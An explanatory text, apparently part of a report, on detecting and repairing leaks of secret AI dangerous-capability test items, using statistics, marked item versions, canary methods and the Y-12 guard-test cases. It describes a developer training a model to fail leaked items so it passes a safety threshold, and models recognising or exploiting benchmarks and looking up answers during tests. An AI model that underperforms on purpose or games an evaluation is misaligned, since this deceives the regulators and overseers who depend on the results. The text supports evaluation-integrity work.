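A test body can also save money by giving shorter leave to people who know fewer current items. Suppose five of the ten know only 30 each. If the body replaces 150 items a quarter, it could replace one such person's items in under three weeks, and all five people's within a quarter. Even if it paid all five for the full three months, the total cost of leave would fall from £725,000 to about £544,000.

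## Noticing a leak and repairing the test

Even a test body that replaces items quickly and pays departing staff to wait before taking a new job will sometimes suspect that a developer has learned part of its test. It can look for signs in the scores, its own records, the model, and what people report. Any of these signs can have an innocent cause, and few point to a particular person.

### Comparing an old form with a fresh one

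The obvious check is to give the same version of the model two forms of the test, one the leaver knew and one made of items nobody outside has seen. In the earlier example, a developer trained its model to fail 80 leaked items out of 100, so a model that could complete 40% of the tasks scored 12%. On a fresh form it would score about 40%.

The test body should compare this gap with its *standard error*, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance from one pair of forms to another:

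standard error = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n is the number of items on each form. With 100 items on each, the standard error is about 5.9 points. The gap of 28 points is about 4.8 standard errors, which would almost never arise by chance.

Smaller leaks are much harder to detect. A leaver who knew 15% of the items would lower the model's average score only to 34.75%. The table shows how many items each form would need for an 80% chance of detecting a leak, if the test body accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm.

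| Leaked share | Average score on the old form | Items needed on each form |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 35 |
| 50% | 22.5% | 106 |
| 30% | 29.5% | 320 |
| 15% | 34.75% | 1,330 |
| 5% | 38.25% | 12,200 |

The example bank has 1,000 items, too few for even one form of 1,330 items. With 100 items on each form, the test body would notice the 15% leak only about one time in eight, but a leak of that size could let a model with a true rate of 22% score below the 20% limit. Because the test body can't count on finding small leaks, it has to limit them beforehand.

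These figures assume that the items are independent and that the two forms are equally difficult. If ten items use the same simulated network, a model that misunderstands the network may fail all ten, so they provide less information than ten independent items would. And if the fresh form is easier, the gap will look like a leak. The test body can check this by giving both forms to a model that the developer finished before the leaver arrived. If that model also does much better on the fresh form, the fresh form is probably easier.

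If the test body already suspects a particular leaver, it can use the exposure record to make a sharper comparison. If the leaver knew 15 of the 100 items, the 40% model would complete about six of them without special training, and would complete one or none only about once in 200 tests. A model trained to fail those items would usually complete one or none. This works only if the leaver passed on nearly everything. If they passed on two of the 15, the model would still complete about five, and the result would look normal.

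Neither comparison detects leaked method knowledge, which can lower the score on the fresh form as well.

### Gaps with innocent causes

The direction of the gap suggests its cause, because deliberate cheating on a test for dangerous abilities lowers the score on the old form, while an accidental leak usually raises it.

Models often do better on familiar tasks even when no insider has helped them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares two models' scores on 89 programming tasks from a known benchmark with their scores on versions that had slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changed tasks may also have been harder.

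A model with web access can find answers during the test itself. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a model that was asked about a specialty food shop. It found and opened a research paper that included the same question, then asked for the "ground truth answer". Another model found a published record of a different model's attempt at the same question. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), an exposed source of answers accounted for 303 of the 352 attempts that an audit flagged. Testers should therefore read the transcripts before they suspect a colleague of leaking the answers.

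Careless preparation can also give answers away. Sculley and colleagues describe a competition to find signals in radio telescope data. The organisers had processed the files in order of the correct answer and forgotten to reset the timestamps, so competitors could work out the answers from the timestamps alone. Items that have run on a developer's own computers may have leaked there, and an old form of the test has had more chances to leak this way than a new one.

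A lower score on the old form can also have causes other than a leak. Test bodies report some of the weaknesses they find, and a developer may have fixed exactly those. A model may also recognise an old test and behave differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses three related public cases, including one in which a model recognised the BrowseComp benchmark and exploited it.

### A sudden change after a hire

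If a developer's results change soon after it hires a former tester, the timing is weak evidence of a leak. Developers release models so often that some release will soon follow almost any hire, and a skilled hire may have made the model safer. The test body can compare the subjects the former tester worked on with those in which they knew no test items. If the score falls in cyberattacks, which they worked on, but not in biology, where they knew no items, a leak is more likely but still not certain, because the developer may have hired them to improve its cyber safeguards.

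It also helps to write down an expected score before the test. An expected score exposed a leak at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee, nine years before the guards there saw their written test in advance. The US Department of Energy (DOE) investigated, and its Office of Inspector General described what happened in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004).

Live exercises at Y-12 cost $50,000 to $85,000 each, so the site ran computer simulations of attacks and checked some of the results with real guards. Before an exercise on 26 June 2003, the simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four attacks, but the guards won all four. The site manager suspected a leak, began an inquiry, and asked the inspector general for help.

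Investigators found that two of the guards had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before. The order of the attacks was secret, but someone who had seen the simulations could tell from certain events which attack was under way. The two guards denied that this had affected what they did or what they told others. The DOE Office of Inspector General concluded that the results were tainted and that nobody should rely on them. The office didn't show that the guards would otherwise have lost, and the simulations may have been wrong.

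An AI test body could predict a model's score from the developer's earlier models and from public tests of related skills. If a model is better than its predecessor at every kind of programming but much worse at the secret cyber tasks, somebody should find out why. The PCAOB missed a similar clue at KPMG, and learned of the leak there only after a partner at the firm became suspicious.

### What access logs can show

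Access logs can show how a test item might have leaked, but they rarely show what anyone intended. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traced how the written test reached Y-12's guards by email. An officer at the guard company mentioned the questions at a daily meeting, then emailed them to the shift captains as a study aid. At least two captains forwarded them to their subordinates.

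The officer's email warned that it "would not be a good idea" for a guard to have the questions in hand during an audit. He said he had meant only that the material was for the guard force, and everyone involved denied intending to cheat. The inspector general doubted the denials but had no direct evidence against them.

An AI tester who opened 60 items on the weekend before accepting a job might have been stealing them or repairing a broken scorer. Someone with no suspicious log entries could also have leaked items, since a person can read them on a colleague's screen or hear about them over the phone. Logs are most useful for deciding whom to talk to first.

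### Showing each person a different version

The test body can make leaks easier to trace by giving each member of staff a slightly different version of an item. In the item about deleting backups, it could vary the manager's name, the folder that holds the warning, the deadline, and the amount of space to free. Ten choices for each would give 10,000 versions. The chance that a developer's training task would match a given tester's version in all four details by coincidence would be about one in 10,000. With 20 testers, the chance that it would match at least one of their versions would be about one in 500.

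The varied details should be ones a person would repeat when describing the item. The test body should also run the test with a separate version that staff don't see in their ordinary work. If that version turned up in the developer's training data, it would more likely have come from the developer's own computers than from a tester's memory.

A match shows which version leaked but may not show who leaked it, because the tester may have shown it to a colleague or left it on her screen. Two testers can also compare their versions, find the differences and mix them to hide the source. *BlackCATT* (2026) defends against this with a Tardos code, which gives each holder a random pattern of marks. Even if several holders combine their copies, the remaining marks should still identify at least one of them. BlackCATT uses the code on copies of trained models. A single test item has too few details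 for such a code, so a test body would have to spread the pattern over many items.

In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) used the closest published method for test items to show that a model had trained on a test. They had a language model write several rewordings of every question, each with its own hidden pattern of word choices. They released one rewording and kept the rest private, then measured how predictable each version was to a suspect model. If a model has seen none of the versions, the released one should not be consistently more predictable than the others.

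In their experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters was trained on 6.7 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words), including a single copy of each of four tests. The method detected all four, and the weakest result would occur by chance about seven times in 10,000. A test body could give each tester a different rewording and check which one the model assigns the highest probability, but there seems to be no published trial of this. The body would need the model's probability for each token, which a developer may not provide. If a former staff member described the item from memory, the description would lose most of the hidden pattern.

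### Marks that survive in a trained model

The many methods for guessing whether a model was trained on a particular text, known as *membership inference*, are a poor basis for an accusation. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, point out that a text may be predictable to a model for reasons other than training on it. To measure how often a method would implicate an innocent developer, someone would have to retrain the model without that text, which is impractical for a large commercial model. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these methods often flag text that merely resembles the training data, so a developer that had written its own tasks about office assistants could look guilty.

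Random marks avoid the problem. Suppose the test body picks a folder number at random from 10,000 possibilities and puts it in an item. It later asks how likely the model finds each of the 10,000 numbers. Zhang and colleagues show that, for a model that never trained on the item:

chance of a false alarm ≤ k / number of possibilities

The test body counts a detection when the real number ranks in the top k on the list. If k is ten, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 1,000. This holds because nothing about an innocent model can depend on a number the test body picked at random.

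*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses random wrong answers instead, and needs only the model's replies. The method adds an odd phrase such as "Trust your intuition" to some multiple-choice questions and labels a randomly chosen option as correct. A model that trains on these questions learns to choose that option whenever the phrase appears. After one training pass through such a test, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave the planted answer to 97.5% of the marked questions, up from 9.2%.

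One planted phrase isn't enough to show a leak, because a clean model choosing among ten options has a 10% chance of favouring the planted one. Two of the five clean models did so on one of the tests. With eight planted phrases, the chance of a clean model favouring at least seven is about one in 1.4 million. This method would work well against someone who stole the files. It would probably fail against a former staff member who remembered the tasks but forgot the planted phrases, or a developer that wrote its own answers.

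Marks in the wording have a similar weakness. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) reworded questions to favour a secret random half of the vocabulary. When training on the test had raised a model's score by about five points on 5,000 questions, they could detect the training with about a two-in-a-million chance of error. On the smallest of their three tests, the chance of error was 6% after a three-point gain. A 100-item form of short questions would contain far less text than that test. The researchers designed the method mainly for accidental leaks, and say that someone could weaken the mark by rewording the questions.

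Finding no mark doesn't clear the developer either. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI paper, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) found that models could repeat a secret shown to them but fail to recall it later, even when training had repeated it many times. Recall became reliable when training required the model to predict the secret itself. A test body should therefore put the mark where a good answer has to include it. In the backup item, the random detail could be the name of the manager the model must ask for permission.

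Later training can also hide evidence of a leak. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tried ten detection methods and reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers on practice tasks, conceals earlier training on a test.

### Reports from insiders

People who saw a leak can say who asked for the items and why, which can't be learned from scores and marks. During the 2003 inquiry at Y-12, investigators interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that managers had been giving guards advance information since the mid-1980s, including which building and wall the attackers would target. In one exercise, guards reportedly learned the exact number of attackers about three weeks ahead.

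The DOE Office of Inspector General found these accounts credible, but nobody had documents to support them. Two employees of the guard company denied the allegations. They said the company trained guards to protect the site's weakest points, which the exercises also tested, so a guard who didn't know this might think someone had leaked the plan.

A developer could say that a training task resembling a secret item came from ordinary preparation. Investigators should therefore ask the person who reports a leak for details that ordinary preparation wouldn't explain, such as the exact pass limit or an arbitrary name in an item. They should also ask how the person learned those details, since the report may be based on office gossip or a grudge.

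### Repairing the test

The test body can begin repairs on suspicion alone. If it replaces 15 items at the invented price of £2,000 each and later finds that nothing leaked, it has lost £30,000. A false accusation could end somebody's career. Repairs should go in this order:

1. *Freeze the affected items.* The test body stops using them in every test, saves the logs, and asks the developer to keep the tested version of the model and its training records. In 2012 the inspectors at Y-12 eventually suspended testing so that they could rewrite the test.
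2. *Bound the damage with the exposure record.* In the example, the model completed 8 of the 20 items the leaver had never seen and 4 of the 80 that the leaver knew. If the score on those 80 means nothing, the true result for the form could be anywhere from 8% to 88%. The other 20 suggest about 40%, but with a standard error of 11 points.
3. *Retest on a fresh form.* If the leaver also knew the methods, different people should write the new items and change the scorer. The model should be the saved version, because the developer may have altered the current one since.
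4. *Correct earlier results.* The test body goes back to the first date on which the developer could have had the items, and reviews every model it has tested since. If a contractor was the source, it has to review the models of that contractor's other clients too.
5. *Tell those who relied on the results.* Officials may have approved a model's use on the strength of a false pass. They need to know which result is now in doubt and when a new one will come, but they don't need to see the items.
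6. *Choose sanctions.* This comes last because it needs the most evidence.

In step 4, the test body should correct the score by leaving out the leaked items, or by counting them all as completed if it wants the worst case. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* instead recalculates scores by marking every leaked item wrong, which moved ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base from first to last among four models. That is cautious when a high score is good, but on a test for dangerous abilities it would make the model look even safer, lowering the 12% in the example to 8%.

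When a retest is impossible because the model is no longer available or the developer refuses, the test body should change the result from a pass to unknown. The Center for Public Integrity's *More fudging on Energy Department guard force tests* reports that an inspector general did this for the guards who protect the US Energy Secretary. Examiners had drilled the guards on the correct answers, so the department could not tell from their good scores in 2011 and 2012 how capable they were.

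### Proof before blame

A gap in scores can show that something is wrong with a test, but it can't identify who leaked it, because three testers, two contractors and the developer's own computers may all have held the same item. Searching the scores for a culprit can also produce false matches. If the test body ran the 15-item comparison described above on forty innocent leavers, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one of them looked guilty.

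Before punishing anyone, the test body should have evidence connecting that person to the developer, such as a message, a copied file, or a traced version of the test that nobody else saw. It should also have checked whether the test could have leaked innocently and heard the person's explanation. Someone like the virologist who unknowingly reused her own problem needs clearer instructions, while someone who copied files and sold them may deserve to be dismissed, sued or prosecuted.

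The test body needs separate evidence against the developer, because the developer may not have known where its training tasks came from. If the developer's managers asked for the items or knowingly used them, the test body could demand outside checks of the developer's training data or publish a finding against it. The EU's AI Office can also use its legal powers. If the developer received the items by accident and reported them, punishing it would discourage future reports.

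Two days after an inspector found the written test in a patrol vehicle at Y-12, the site's main contractor formally ordered the guard company to fix the problems that had caused the leak. Oak Ridge Today later reported that the guard company had lost its contract, though the break-in that July may have been a bigger reason than the leak.

The officer who had emailed the questions to the captains gave investigators a copy of his email that left out the words about guards having the questions in hand during an audit. He said he had considered altering the email, decided against it, and then printed the wrong version by mistake. The company dismissed him because it believed he had been less than truthful about the copy, not because he had emailed the questions. The DOE Office of Inspector General couldn't determine whether the copy was a mistake or an attempted cover-up.
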